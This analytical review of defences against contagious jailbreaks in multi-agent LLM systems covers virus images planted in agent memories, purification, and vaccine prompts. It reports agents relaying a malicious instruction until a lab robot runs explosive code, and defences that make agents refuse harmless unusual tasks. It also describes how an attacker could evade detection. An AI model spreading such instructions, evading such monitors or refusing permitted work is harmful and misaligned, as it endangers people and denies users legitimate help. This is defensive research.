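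The paper's experiments do not fit the contact formula either. In one test, 32 of the 128 agents carried the virus sample at the start, and Ma and colleagues report that the infection rate returned to zero within two or three rounds. Under the contact formula, about 5 per cent of agents would still be infected after three rounds, even if every contact led to recovery and no agent was newly infected.

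The mistake understates how fast purification can work. The older infection equation instead implies that the infection dies out when β ≤ 2γ, where γ is the probability that purification clears an infected agent in each round. Since β cannot exceed 1, a defence could meet this condition against any virus sample without detecting every infection at once, as long as it kept clearing at least half the infected agents in every round.

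The assumption about purified agents is harder to defend. Purification introduces no picture for the agents to converge on, but it can delete harmless pictures along with the virus sample, and in a closed simulation some of these may have no other copies. On InternVL2, entropy retention ended at 54 per cent even though no agent misbehaved in any of the 64 rounds, so a zero infection rate did not guarantee benign entropy. Either purification changed what healthy agents retrieved, or some agents carried the virus sample without misbehaving, but the paper does not establish which.

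The benign system may also become less varied, even without an attack. The number of different images in circulation can only stay the same or fall unless new ones are added. In the LLaVA-1.5 baseline, the scatter of the chats around their average meaning fell from 0.65 at round 4 to 0.38 at round 64, although it hardly changed on InternVL2. The theorem concerns the limit after unlimited rounds, by which time the benign system could have lost much of its variety.

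## How diversity of interaction is measured

Judging whether a defence preserved diversity requires first choosing what should vary. Ma and colleagues use three system-wide measures. Entropy retention describes the pictures that agents retrieve, while distance from baseline and semantic dispersion describe what the agents say about them. A system can appear diverse on one of these measures after losing its diversity on another.

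### Entropy retention

After T rounds, entropy retention is

retention = 100% × (Ê₁ + Ê₂ + … + Ê_T) / (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_T)

where Ê is the tested system's entropy in each round and E is the baseline's.

Suppose four questioners retrieve pictures A, B, C and D in the baseline. The entropy is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. In the tested system they retrieve C, C, C and A, so the entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or 0.562 nats. Retention for that round is 0.562/1.386, or about 41 per cent.

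Retention is a running total, so it is slow to reflect changes in the tested system's variety. Suppose the baseline's entropy stays constant. If the tested system stays normal for 16 rounds and then permanently loses all its variety, retention is still 50 per cent at round 32 and 25 per cent at round 64. If it instead has no variety for the first 16 rounds and then recovers completely, retention is only 75 per cent at round 64.

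The lag can even hide the direction of change. In the undefended run, retention fell from 61 per cent at round 16 to 38 per cent at round 32 and 28 per cent at round 64. If the baseline's entropy was constant, these totals imply averages of 15 per cent over rounds 17 to 32 and 18 per cent over rounds 33 to 64, so the running total kept falling after the system had stopped losing variety. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by also plotting entropy round by round.

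Ma and colleagues probably cap their published retention figures at 100 per cent, although their formula has no cap. For their own defence, they report exactly 100.00 per cent at every checkpoint in all eight attack settings on LLaVA-1.5. The chats in those runs differed from the baseline's, and two different runs would rarely match in total entropy to the second decimal place. A cap would hide any run more varied than the baseline, which would make it harder to judge how much retention varies by chance.

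System-wide entropy also mixes variety between agents with variety in what each agent does over time. If each questioner retrieved the same picture in every round, and no two questioners shared a picture, entropy would always be at its maximum even though no agent ever changed the subject. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) measures the two separately. It measures how often each agent reuses words and opening phrases, then compares word frequencies between agents to see whether they sound alike.

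### Distance from baseline and semantic dispersion

The other two measures use embeddings of the chats. Let v be the vector of one chat, n the number of chats in a round, m̂ the average of the tested system's vectors in that round, and m the average of the baseline's. Then:

distance from baseline = 1 − sim(m̂, m)

semantic dispersion = (1/n) Σ ‖v − m̂‖²

The distance is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Ma and colleagues interpret a small distance as a sign that diversity survived, but the formula compares only the average content of the chats. If all the agents switched from furniture to the weather, the distance would be large even if their remarks about the weather were varied. The distance can also be zero when the agents all repeat one remark, because that remark can have the same direction as the average of many different ones.

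It is also unclear how much distance arises by chance. The baseline's distance from itself is zero by definition, and Ma and colleagues do not report the distance between two separate benign runs, which would differ somewhat because of random pairing and random variation in the generated text. Ma and colleagues' defence has an average distance of 0.10 in most LLaVA-1.5 settings, but without a second benign run we cannot tell whether the defence caused any of it.

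Dispersion is the average squared distance of the chat embeddings from their mean, m̂. If every embedding has length 1, as is common, dispersion equals 1 − ‖m̂‖². Embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so a varied set of chats has a short mean vector and high dispersion.

Dispersion does not depend on the pictures. It can stay high when every agent is looking at the same cushion, if one asks about the fabric, another about the price and a third about a friend's living room. Infection can also raise dispersion. If half the agents are repeating an abusive sentence and the rest are chatting normally, the distance between the two groups can make the population more dispersed than a healthy one.

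### Cases in which the measures disagree

A small example shows how the three measures differ. In the baseline, four agents discuss a cushion, a pillow, a toaster and a kettle, and their chats have the vectors (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The average is (0.7, 0), so the dispersion is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. The table compares this round with three alternatives.

| System | Retention | Distance | Dispersion |
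|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 0 | 0.51 |
| Three agents retrieve the toaster and one the cushion, but the chats cover the same range of topics as before | 41% | 0 | 0.51 |
| Four different pictures, but every agent makes the same remark, with vector (1, 0) | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Four new pictures and equally varied chats, with every vector turned by 90 degrees | 100% | 1 | 0.51 |

In each alternative, two measures match the baseline and the third either changes as much as it can or falls sharply. Only the last system keeps all its variety, and it has the worst possible distance for an unrelated topic.

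The same disagreement appears in the experiments. Under the border attack of width 10, Cowpox finished with a retention of 60 per cent, which indicates a loss of variety, but its dispersion was 0.53, compared with 0.38 in the baseline, and its distance from baseline was 0.58. The agents retrieved a narrower range of pictures, while their chats were more scattered than in the baseline and covered different subjects. Ma and colleagues accept that Cowpox keeps dispersion high, and cite the distance as evidence that the cure biases what agents talk about. This bias is a real side effect, but it does not show that the agents became more alike. The evidence for that comes mainly from retrieval entropy.

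### Pairwise similarity and effective rank

Researchers who study groups of agents working on a joint task often compare the agents' reasoning directly. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) gave 100 grade-school maths problems to three copies of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, prompted to act as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Each copy wrote a short piece of reasoning, and Patel computed its embedding.

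Mean pairwise similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of agents. It came to 0.888, so the different roles had done little to separate the agents' reasoning. For vectors of length 1, this statistic contains the same information as dispersion:

dispersion = (1 − 1/n) × (1 − mean pairwise similarity)

A study that reports both has therefore not checked one result against another.

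Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the vectors cover. One stacks the agents' vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values, which describe how far the set extends in each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p, and then:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p log p)

Three identical vectors have an effective rank of 1, and three perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 3. Patel's committee averaged 2.17, which the paper interprets as the diversity of roughly two independent chains of reasoning.

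That interpretation is too generous. The table compares a committee in which every pair of agents has a similarity of 0.888 with one in which two agents are identical and the third is unrelated to them. The table also includes the Vendi Score, a similar effective number that uses the squares of the singular values.

| Committee | Mean similarity | Effective rank | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three near-duplicates | 0.89 | 2.22 | 1.37 |
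| Two identical agents and one unrelated | 0.33 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The second committee contains two independent lines of reasoning, but its effective rank is lower than that of the near-duplicates. Effective rank gives a lot of weight to small differences, so three slightly different vectors can score above two. The Vendi Score ranks the second committee higher, which is more sensible.

The scores also depend on the encoder, the model that computes the embeddings. When Patel used another encoder on a 50-question subset, mean similarity rose to 0.908 and effective rank fell to 2.09. All three agents were also answering the same question, so part of the similarity reflects the shared topic rather than similar reasoning, as Patel acknowledges. A useful comparison would be the similarity between unrelated models, or between people, answering the same problems.

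Patel also tested a voting rule that gives more weight to agents whose reasoning is far from the others'. One version first made the vectors representing that reasoning exactly perpendicular, which brought similarity to 0 and effective rank to 3 without changing the reasoning itself. It answered 83 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 87 per cent for a version that used the original vectors. This difference is within the variation between runs, but there was no sign that the adjustment helped.

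### Rarity and the choice of similarity

Another approach, described in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), treats the diversity of a community as the average rarity of its members. The idea comes from ecology, and *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) defines it exactly. A species that makes up a share p of the community has rarity 1/p, and the community's diversity is the geometric mean of these rarities, weighted by the shares. This equals exp(E), where E is the Shannon entropy in nats.

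The result is an effective number, the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity. If four questioners retrieve A, B, C and D, the effective number is 4. If they retrieve C, C, C and A, it is 1.75, since C has a rarity of 1.33 and A has a rarity of 4.

Effective numbers make large losses easier to recognise. If a population moves from using 64 pictures equally to using eight equally, its entropy falls from 4.16 to 2.08 nats, so retention for that round is 50 per cent. The effective number falls from 64 to eight, a loss of seven-eighths. Because entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of pictures, retention understates the loss when the baseline is diverse. For similar reasons, *How to partition diversity* (2014) endorses the argument that diversity measures should always be effective numbers.

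The same framework can take account of similar pictures. It replaces the share of picture i with the share of pictures like it:

s_i = Σ_j z_ij p_j

Here z_ij is the similarity between pictures i and j, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The rarity of picture i is 1/s_i. Eight equally common photographs of different toasters have an effective number of 8 if they count as entirely distinct. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, each s_i is 0.9125, and the effective number falls to 1.1.

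Someone still has to decide what counts as similar. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, and asks the people affected to specify which differences matter. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote short love stories about a nurse under five conditions, with about 200 stories in each. When the model received only the basic request, which gave no hint of gender, a panel of AI judges gave the stories an average score of 0.73 for having a female nurse and 0.02 for having a male one. A measure of vocabulary would not reveal that pattern, because stories that share it can still differ in plot and wording. In the paired-chat simulation, a remark about a cushion's price and one about its fabric are alike if compared by picture, but different if compared by question.

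Rios-Sialer adds that some homogenisation is desirable, since a model's output should not range evenly from harmless to toxic. Variety among harmful chats should therefore not count in favour of a defence against contagion. A recovered population may be less dispersed than a half-infected one simply because the abuse has stopped.

### The same idea in different words

Even with the right notion of similarity, a score may fail to capture it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat this as a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Their report, for the Gradient Institute in Australia, advises organisations that control all the agents in a system. It recommends measures such as embedding similarity, entropy and rates of disagreement for detecting agents that share the same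 weaknesses, but warns that agents can inflate a diversity score by expressing one idea in different words. Similar wording can also conceal different reasoning, which can make the score too low.

Suppose five agents review a business plan and all miss the same legal problem. One writes a list, another a formal memo and a third a friendly note. Their reviews would score as diverse on a word-based measure, and their embeddings might also differ because of tone, even though the five agents together find no more errors than one would.

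Measures of wording are the most exposed to this problem. *Interaction Theater* (2026) computes the entropy of each agent's words and checks how well pairs of its comments compress together, since two near-identical texts compress to little more than the size of one. Both measures take little compute, but swapping in synonyms could improve either score. The study therefore checks them against embeddings and a judge model's verdicts.

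*More Is Not More* (2026) extracts individual opinions from each response and compares them, so that a long group discussion does not gain an advantage over a single paragraph from its format. This should reduce the effect of tone and length, although a language model doing the extraction could merge distinct opinions or split one into several.

Diversity metrics can also be checked against human judgement. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, five experts judged which sets of research proposals were more diverse. The Vendi Score agreed with them in 87 per cent of cases and mean pairwise distance in 81 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that embeddings capture differences between research proposals. The same may not be true of the short chats about household objects that Ma and colleagues studied, and they report no such check.

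Another weakness of their evaluation is that it rewards much the same quantities that their defence acts on. The defence diagnoses infection from low retrieval entropy and low semantic diversity inside an agent, then deletes the pictures that seem responsible. High scores are therefore partly a consequence of its design. A human comparison or a test on a task would be more independent.

### What a sound measurement needs

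A benign baseline is essential because healthy systems also change over time. It needs more than one run, because a single run can't show how much healthy systems normally differ. With ten benign runs, one could check whether a defended system falls within their range.

The defended and undefended systems also need repeated runs. Reid and colleagues point out that agent simulations are random and must be restarted many times to estimate how often something goes wrong. When Patel repeated the maths experiment, accuracy moved by one to three points while the similarity scores barely changed. The scores may be less stable in the paired-chat simulation, where each chat alters the albums and histories that shape later ones. Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can conclude little from small differences in their tables.

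Repeating a discussion can also reveal a loss of diversity that is not visible in a single conversation. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that dispersion rose during individual discussions as agents elaborated on a shared direction, but the proposals from separate discussions still resembled one another.

No single measure of diversity is adequate, so a study should use several that can fail independently. Retrieval entropy and dispersion are useful together because retrieval entropy concerns images and dispersion concerns conversation. Pairing dispersion with mean pairwise similarity is not useful, since either can be calculated from the other.

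A measure of diversity should also reflect the value of what the agents produce. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) proposes effective entropy, which sums −p log p over correct answers only, where p is the probability that the model gives each one, so random errors add nothing to the score. But a model that always gives the same correct answer scores 0, the same as a model that is always wrong. A model that gives that correct answer half the time and is otherwise wrong scores 0.35. The paper acknowledges that its measure combines correctness with variety, and that variety among the correct answers needs separate evaluation.

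*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models a group with K independent sources of information, each with a probability a of supplying relevant evidence that the others missed. The share of the original uncertainty that remains is at most (1 − a)^K. Three sources with a = 0.3 leave at most 34 per cent, while six with a = 0.1 could leave as much as 53 per cent. Doubling the number of sources can therefore reduce uncertainty less than choosing sources that are more likely to supply such evidence.

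Such a test would require adding a shared task to the paired-chat simulation. For example, researchers could ask the agents to collect facts about the objects in their albums, then count how many different correct facts the whole population finds with and without each defence.

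## Local purification inside each agent

Ma and colleagues call their defence Foresight-Guided Local Purification. Each agent runs it on its own memory before chatting with another agent. The agent first simulates a few conversations. If they all turn out alike, the defence treats the agent as infected, searches its album for the image responsible and deletes it.

The defence needs no training. It uses the agent's model unchanged and reads and edits only the album and chat history. Cowpox, by contrast, has to tune a picture against the retrieval module, which requires access to that module's internals.

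### Rehearsing conversations

At each check, the defence randomly draws an even number of personas (four by default) from a pool and pairs them. In each pair, one persona asks and the other answers, with the agent's own model playing both. This rehearsal follows the same steps as a real chat and uses pictures from the agent's real album. It runs entirely inside the agent, so a virus sample that turns up can't reach other agents.

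The personas are meant to make the agents' behaviour more varied. Gu and colleagues show one agent's album, which includes an arcade game, a kitchen island and a judge's bell. A character who loves games would probably plan to talk about the arcade game, and a keen cook about the kitchen island. If the album also holds a virus sample, the two characters still write different plans, but the retrieval module returns the virus sample for both, and the model then produces the same abusive sentence each time.

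The defence measures this loss of variety in two ways. It computes the entropy of the retrieved pictures, using the same formula as for the whole system but applying it to one agent's rehearsals. It also computes

text diversity = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of rehearsed chats)

The agent counts as infected only if both numbers are at or below their thresholds. Ma and colleagues set each threshold using data from healthy systems, choosing the value that a given share of healthy agents fall below. Raising that share catches more infected agents but also flags more healthy ones.

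### Two retrievals per check

The formulas in the paper allow for one retrieval per pair, so four personas yield only two retrieved pictures. The entropy is then either zero, if the pictures match, or ln 2 (0.69), if they differ. With a threshold between these values, the entropy test only checks whether the two pictures match. Every agent would meet the entropy condition at a threshold of 0.69, so the decision would depend only on the text.

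Healthy agents sometimes retrieve the same picture twice by chance. If an agent were equally likely to pick any of ten pictures, this would happen in 10 per cent of checks. When Ma and colleagues used the entropy test without the text test, it flagged 12.3 per cent of healthy agents, which is close to the rate expected from comparing two retrievals.

Other details in the paper suggest more than two retrievals. Ma and colleagues say the simulation runs over several rounds, and they report results for two personas. With two personas, the formulas would give a single retrieval, an entropy that is always zero, and a text diversity that requires dividing by zero. The code may therefore run several chats per pair or handle the two-persona case separately. If it does use only two retrievals, the entropy test is much cruder than its formula suggests.

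### Tracing the virus sample

An alarm shows that something in the album is making the rehearsals alike, but not which picture. To decide where to look, the defence compares the average embedding of the current rehearsals with the average from the previous check:

drift = 1 − sim(current average, previous average)

If the drift exceeds the highest value seen in healthy systems, the agent has probably just caught the virus sample. The sample should be the newest picture in the album, so the defence deletes the latest entry from both the album and the chat history. In one test, Ma and colleagues planted a virus sample at round 6, and the drift rose sharply. In an agent with an older infection, the drift stayed low until they removed the virus sample at round 10, when it jumped.

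A wrong guess at this stage does little harm. If the virus sample is actually an older picture, the agent loses one harmless picture and remains infected. The drift will probably be low by the next check, and the defence will then search the whole album.

The defence searches the album by repeating the rehearsals with only part of it available for retrieval. If the rehearsals are varied, it keeps that part. If they are alike, it splits the part in two and tests each half the same way, until a suspect group has three pictures or fewer. It then deletes the whole group.

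The table traces this search through the album that Gu and colleagues print, with a virus sample replacing the arcade game. Five pictures cannot be split in half, so the example divides them into groups of two and three.

| Pictures available | Rehearsals | Action |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Alike | Split into two groups of five |
| Utility pole, toaster, study chair, virus sample, waste bin | Alike | Split into two and three |
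| Utility pole, toaster | Varied | Keep both |
| Study chair, virus sample, waste bin | Alike | Delete all three |
| Kimono stand, kitchen island, shop sign, judge's bell, flamingo | Varied | Keep all five |

The search takes five checks. It removes the virus sample and two harmless pictures, the study chair and the waste bin, leaving seven harmless pictures in the album. Because the search edits only the album, the agent's chat history may still contain the abusive sentence until three new chats push it out.

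Searching down to single pictures would spare the chair and the bin, but the diagnosis gets less reliable as the group shrinks, because two random retrievals match more often. They match 20 per cent of the time with five pictures, 33 per cent with three and 50 per cent with two. With one picture they always match, so only the text could show whether that picture was harmful. The paper doesn't explain its choice of three, but the rising rate of chance matches is a good reason not to go much lower.

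### The price in harmless pictures

Ma and colleagues tested the deletion step on 1,000 agents, of which 40 per cent carried one virus sample, 40 per cent carried two and 20 per cent were healthy. It removed 97.7 per cent of the virus samples and kept 80.6 per cent of the harmless pictures. A simpler rule, deleting the newer half of every infected album, removed only about half the virus samples, as expected if they sat at random positions.

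The stopping size causes nearly all of the loss of harmless pictures. Suppose that every diagnosis is correct, virus samples sit at random positions, and the defence always searches by halving. An album of ten with one virus sample then keeps 82 per cent of its harmless pictures on average, and an album of ten with two keeps 66 per cent. Healthy albums keep everything. For the mix of agents in this test, the overall figure is 80.4 per cent, almost exactly the experimental result. A more accurate diagnosis would therefore save few extra pictures unless the search also continued to smaller groups.

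The loss would matter less in a larger memory. Removing a virus sample also removes at most two harmless pictures, whatever the size of the album, so an agent with 100 pictures would lose about 2 per cent of them. Acting early also limits the loss. If the defence clears four infected agents before the virus sample spreads, the 128 agents together lose about six of their nearly 1,280 harmless pictures.

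### Detection and false alarms

In a separate test of the diagnosis, the defence caught 88 to 100 per cent of infected agents, depending on the attack setting, and flagged 5.7 to 7.1 per cent of healthy agents.

Ma and colleagues state that 70 per cent of the agents in this test carried a virus sample, but this is inconsistent with their other figures. They report that about 86 per cent of alarms were correct, but with 70 per cent of agents infected, it would have been about 97 per cent. Their other figures all fit 30 per cent of agents being infected, so the paper has probably swapped the two groups. The proportion of infected agents strongly affects the share of alarms that are correct, but not the detection and false alarm rates.

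At the start of an outbreak, that share would be low. With four carriers among 128 agents, the defence would raise about four correct alarms and eight false ones. Every alarm is false in a system that nobody attacks, and 128 healthy agents that each ran one check per round would raise roughly 500 of them over 64 rounds. Wu and colleagues could dismiss false alarms as a minor problem because only a few Cowpox agents can raise them, but in this defence every agent can.

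During a halving search, the defence deletes a group only if it fails the test at every stage, so a false alarm does not always remove a picture. The retention figure of 80.6 per cent also implies few mistaken deletions in healthy albums. The response to high drift has no second check, so a false alarm there immediately removes the newest picture and the latest exchange. An agent's topics change through new pictures, so these deletions could slow the circulation of ideas even in a healthy system. Ma and colleagues do not count the pictures their defence deletes over a full run without an attack, which would be the most direct measure of this harm.

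### What the personas contribute

Ma and colleagues removed parts of the diagnosis one at a time to find out which ones matter. The F1 score in the table combines the share of infected agents caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and is high only when both are high.

| Version | Infected agents caught | Healthy agents flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical personas, both measures | 22.9% | 18.8% | 26.8% |
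| Different personas, entropy only | 96.7% | 12.3% | 85.8% |
| Different personas, text only | 91.3% | 7.5% | 87.4% |
| Different personas, both measures | 95.4% | 6.8% | 90.3% |

With identical personas, the defence flagged infected agents only slightly more often than healthy ones. This makes sense because a healthy agent that plays the same character twice also tends to repeat itself. The result is strong evidence that the personas need to differ.

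The evidence for combining the two measures is much weaker. With the same rehearsals and thresholds, a rule that requires both entropy and text diversity to be low cannot catch more agents than the text test alone. Yet the combined version caught 95.4 per cent and the text test 91.3 per cent, so the two figures must come from different rehearsals or thresholds. In another of the paper's tests, the full version with four personas scored 87.4 per cent, lower than the text test alone scored here.

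The number of personas matters too, and it determines most of the computing cost.

| Personas | Infected agents caught | Healthy agents flagged | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 26.4% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 5.5% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 5.5% | 4.0 |

With one or two personas, the diagnosis was no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues chose four as a compromise. Using six detected nearly every infected agent and raised fewer false alarms, but took about 50% longer.

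The relative times compare each version with the one-persona version of the same defence, so "2.0" means twice as long as that version. The slowdown compared with an undefended system is probably larger. A real chat requires three model outputs (a plan, a question and an answer), so 128 agents chatting in pairs generate 192 outputs per round. If each agent also rehearses two chats before every round, that adds 768 outputs, making the total five times as large. A halving search like the one traced above adds more, though running the rehearsals in parallel could shorten the wait.

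### Sameness as a symptom

Security researchers used low variety as a warning sign before anyone applied it to groups of agents. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses it to detect trojan attacks on image classifiers. In a trojan attack, someone trains a classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a secret mark appears in the picture. For example, a stop sign with a certain sticker might always be classified as a speed limit sign. The defender blends each incoming picture with many others and classifies the blends. The answers vary if the picture is clean, but if it contains the mark they stay the same and their entropy is close to zero.

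As in the paired-chat defence, the defender sets the threshold using only healthy cases, so they do not need to have seen the attack. With the threshold set to reject 1 per cent of clean pictures, the method missed fewer than 2 per cent of marked ones in every main test. Gao and colleagues mostly used 100 blends per picture, though they found that ten were enough on a set of traffic signs. Two rehearsed chats provide far less information, which probably explains part of the higher false alarm rate in the agents.

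This kind of signal does not depend on judging what is harmful, so the purification defence would catch a new kind of harm as long as it made the agent repetitive, whereas the inspector in Cowpox can miss a kind of harm it was not built for. For the same reason, the purification defence can mistake harmless repetition for infection. An agent that Cowpox had cured, and that now discussed the same cushion in every chat, would probably fail both tests and lose the cure, so the two defences may not work well together.

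The defence could flag a legitimate specialist. For example, an agent that helps repair one model of pump might consult the same wiring diagram for almost every question. Different personas would retrieve that diagram and receive similar answers, so both measures would be low. With no sudden change of meaning, the defence would search the album and delete the diagram the agent most needs.

Less extreme specialists would trigger fewer false alarms. An agent with ten different pump diagrams might talk only about pumps, but different personas could still retrieve different diagrams, and high entropy alone is enough to prevent an alarm. The rehearsals also replace the agent's own persona with random ones, so an agent with narrow interests but a varied album should pass. False alarms are most likely when one item really is the best match for most requests.

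The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because they use Gu and colleagues' simulation, which fills each album with random pictures. Every healthy agent therefore starts as a generalist, and the thresholds reflect that. Ma and colleagues also report no results for the terse prompts, under which healthy chats are more alike. A threshold based on each agent's own history might protect specialists, but only if that history is known to be healthy.

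### Could an attacker avoid detection?

Ma and colleagues say their defence is "inherently more robust" to adaptive attacks. They argue that a virus sample has to produce repetitive behaviour to spread, while avoiding detection requires varied behaviour, so an attacker can't achieve both. They offer this only as an argument and report no test like the one Wu and colleagues ran against Cowpox.

The argument is fairly convincing for retrieval. Suppose the retrieval module returns the virus sample with probability β in each real or rehearsed chat, and the defence catches it only when both rehearsals return it, which has probability β². Albums also lose an old picture after about twenty rounds, which adds roughly 0.05 to the recovery rate. The infection equation then settles at

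1 − 2(β² + 0.05)/β

A virus sample that is always retrieved dies out at once. One that is retrieved less often survives longer but infects fewer agents per round. The attacker does best with a β of about 0.22, and even then only about 11 per cent of agents carry the virus sample in the long run.

Varying the text would be an easier way for the attacker to evade the defence. The defence raises an alarm only if both measures are low, so an agent whose harmful chats varied enough would pass even if every rehearsal returned the same picture. The attacker would not have to give up any retrieval. With β = 1 and the virus sample removed only by the slow turnover of the album, the same equation settles at 90 per cent. Making a picture that causes varied harm may be difficult, but Gu and colleagues found that infected agents sometimes added irrelevant text to the target sentence, so some variation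 occurs without any effort from the attacker.

Flagging agents for low entropy alone would close this gap, but in the ablation that version flagged 12.3 per cent of healthy agents instead of 6.8 per cent, so better protection against an adaptive attacker would put more harmless memories at risk of deletion.

Research on trojan detection also gives reason for caution. Gao and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who tried to disguise the low entropy, and reported that it still worked. A year later, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) described a way to give marked and clean pictures matching entropies, so that no threshold could separate them. That attacker could retrain the classifier, a much greater power than planting one picture in an album, so the result does not carry over directly. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may miss a mark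 that works only on certain kinds of pictures. A virus sample that affected only some personas would pose a similar problem here.

### Where the defence would have to run

Local purification protects only the agents that run it, whereas Cowpox is for defenders who control only a few agents. In the earlier infection equation example (β = 0.8, γ = 0.1), each carrier infects four others at the start of an outbreak. If some agents purify themselves perfectly, a carrier can cause lasting infections only among the rest. More than three-quarters of the agents would have to run the defence for each carrier to cause fewer than one lasting infection. Ma and colleagues report no test in which only some agents run it. The defence therefore suits a company that operates all its own agents better than an open network in which anyone can add an agent.

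Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested attacks that use images, and that agents that exchange only text or do other kinds of task may behave differently. The halving search requires removing one stored item without damaging the others. This is possible with pictures in an album, but a harmful instruction in a text memory may have spread to summaries and later notes, where it would remain after the original was deleted.

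They also acknowledge that the checks add computation, which could become a burden in large systems or long runs, and suggest that agents could run them while idle. That would reduce delays, but the defence blocks contagion by checking an agent before it chats. A busy agent that postponed its check could pass the virus sample to a new partner in every chat where it asked the question.

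## Planted memories and written warnings in text-based agents

Harmful text is harder to remove from an agent's memory than a picture is, so two studies gave every agent some text in advance to help it resist harmful instructions. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested false memories and general safety instructions, and *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues) tested a one-paragraph warning. These defences add only a little text for the model to read, but text that makes agents suspicious of attacks may also make them suspicious of each other.

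### Seven agents in a laboratory

Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, which look for the best microwave conditions for making certain porous crystals. Atlas manages the project, Deng operates the laboratory robot, and the others have specialist roles. All seven can message each other and run Python code.

Each simulation starts with an ordinary research instruction to Atlas. After the agents have processed two messages, the experimenters send one of them a malicious instruction meant to make the robot mix chemicals that explode. They never send it to Atlas, which has authority over the others, or to Deng, which would probably obey without spreading it. The instruction therefore has to travel from agent to agent. In one undefended run, Faraday passed it to Curie, Curie to Atlas, and Atlas to Deng, which ran the code.

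The agents in this chain rewrote the instruction as they passed it on, so a defence that looked for exact copies would miss most of the spread. In the paired-chat simulation, by contrast, every infected agent holds a copy of the same picture.

The researchers compared four defences, each given to all seven agents:

- **Passive vaccine:** a false memory, placed at the start of the agent's history, in which the agent receives a malicious request and refuses it.
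- **Active vaccine:** a similar memory in which the agent also messages its colleagues to stop the request from spreading.
- **Passive instruction:** general guidance in the system prompt (the standing text that tells a model how to behave) to beware of suspicious messages.
- **Active instruction:** similar guidance that also tells the agent to counteract the spread.

None of this text mentions explosions. In one vaccine, for example, the malicious request is to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address.

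### Safety and willingness, model by model

Peigné and colleagues ran 36 simulations for each defence on each of five OpenAI models and counted those that ended without an explosion. A second experiment measured the agents' willingness to collaborate. The researchers took 30 agents with seven-message histories from ordinary runs, added a defence and gave each agent six harmless but unusual tasks. GPT-4o judged whether the agent complied.

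In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of runs without an explosion, and the second is the percentage of unusual tasks accepted.

| Model | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 / 92 | 72 / 80 | 67 / 88 | 94 / 97 | 81 / 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 / 64 | 100 / 29 | 100 / 43 | 94 / 64 | 92 / 63 |
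| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81 / 98 | 94 / 68 | 92 / 74 | 78 / 97 | 97 / 97 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81 / 92 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 17 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 / 92 | 69 / 64 | 81 / 78 | 50 / 91 | 86 / 91 |
| Published average | 77 / 87 | 87 / 52 | 88 / 61 | 83 / 88 | 90 / 88 |

The instructions made agents much less willing to take on unusual tasks, while the vaccines had almost no effect on willingness. The paper's abstract attributes reduced collaboration to the defences in general, but in these figures only the instructions reduced it. The contrast was clearest in the August version of GPT-4o. It never caused an explosion with either active instructions or the passive vaccine, but it accepted only 17 per cent of the harmless tasks with the instructions, compared with 92 per cent with the vaccine.

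The ranking on safety is less certain. The active vaccine's lead over the active instruction is only four runs out of 180, and all of it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. On the other four models combined, the active instruction did better by one run. The passive vaccine's average gain over no defence, 12 runs out of 180, could also be chance. The other three defences clearly helped on average, though GPT-3.5 Turbo had more explosions with the two instructions (10 and 12 in 36 runs) than with no defence (5).

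Explosions are also an indirect measure of spread. When the researchers classified the agents' messages, they found that both kinds of defence reduced the number of messages from compromised agents, by up to 2.8 for GPT-4 Turbo with passive instructions. But a run counts as safe whenever nothing explodes, even if the agents have stopped talking to each other and their research has stalled.

The published acceptance averages do not match the five listed models. A sixth model would account for both the averages and the paper's total of 5,400 trials, since five models would give 4,500. The averages differ by at most about one percentage point, which is too small to affect the comparison.

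### What a false memory might teach

A vaccine works because language models tend to follow examples in the text they are given. An agent whose history shows it refusing a malicious request is more likely to refuse the next one, but it may also start refusing harmless requests.

The longer preprint of *Multi-Agent Security Tax* includes sample vaccines, in which the agent treats the oddness of a request as a reason for suspicion. An agent could learn from such a memory to refuse requests to give away laboratory property, or to refuse any unusual request. If it learned the second lesson, it would turn down a colleague who wanted toxicity data on a solvent the laboratory had never used.

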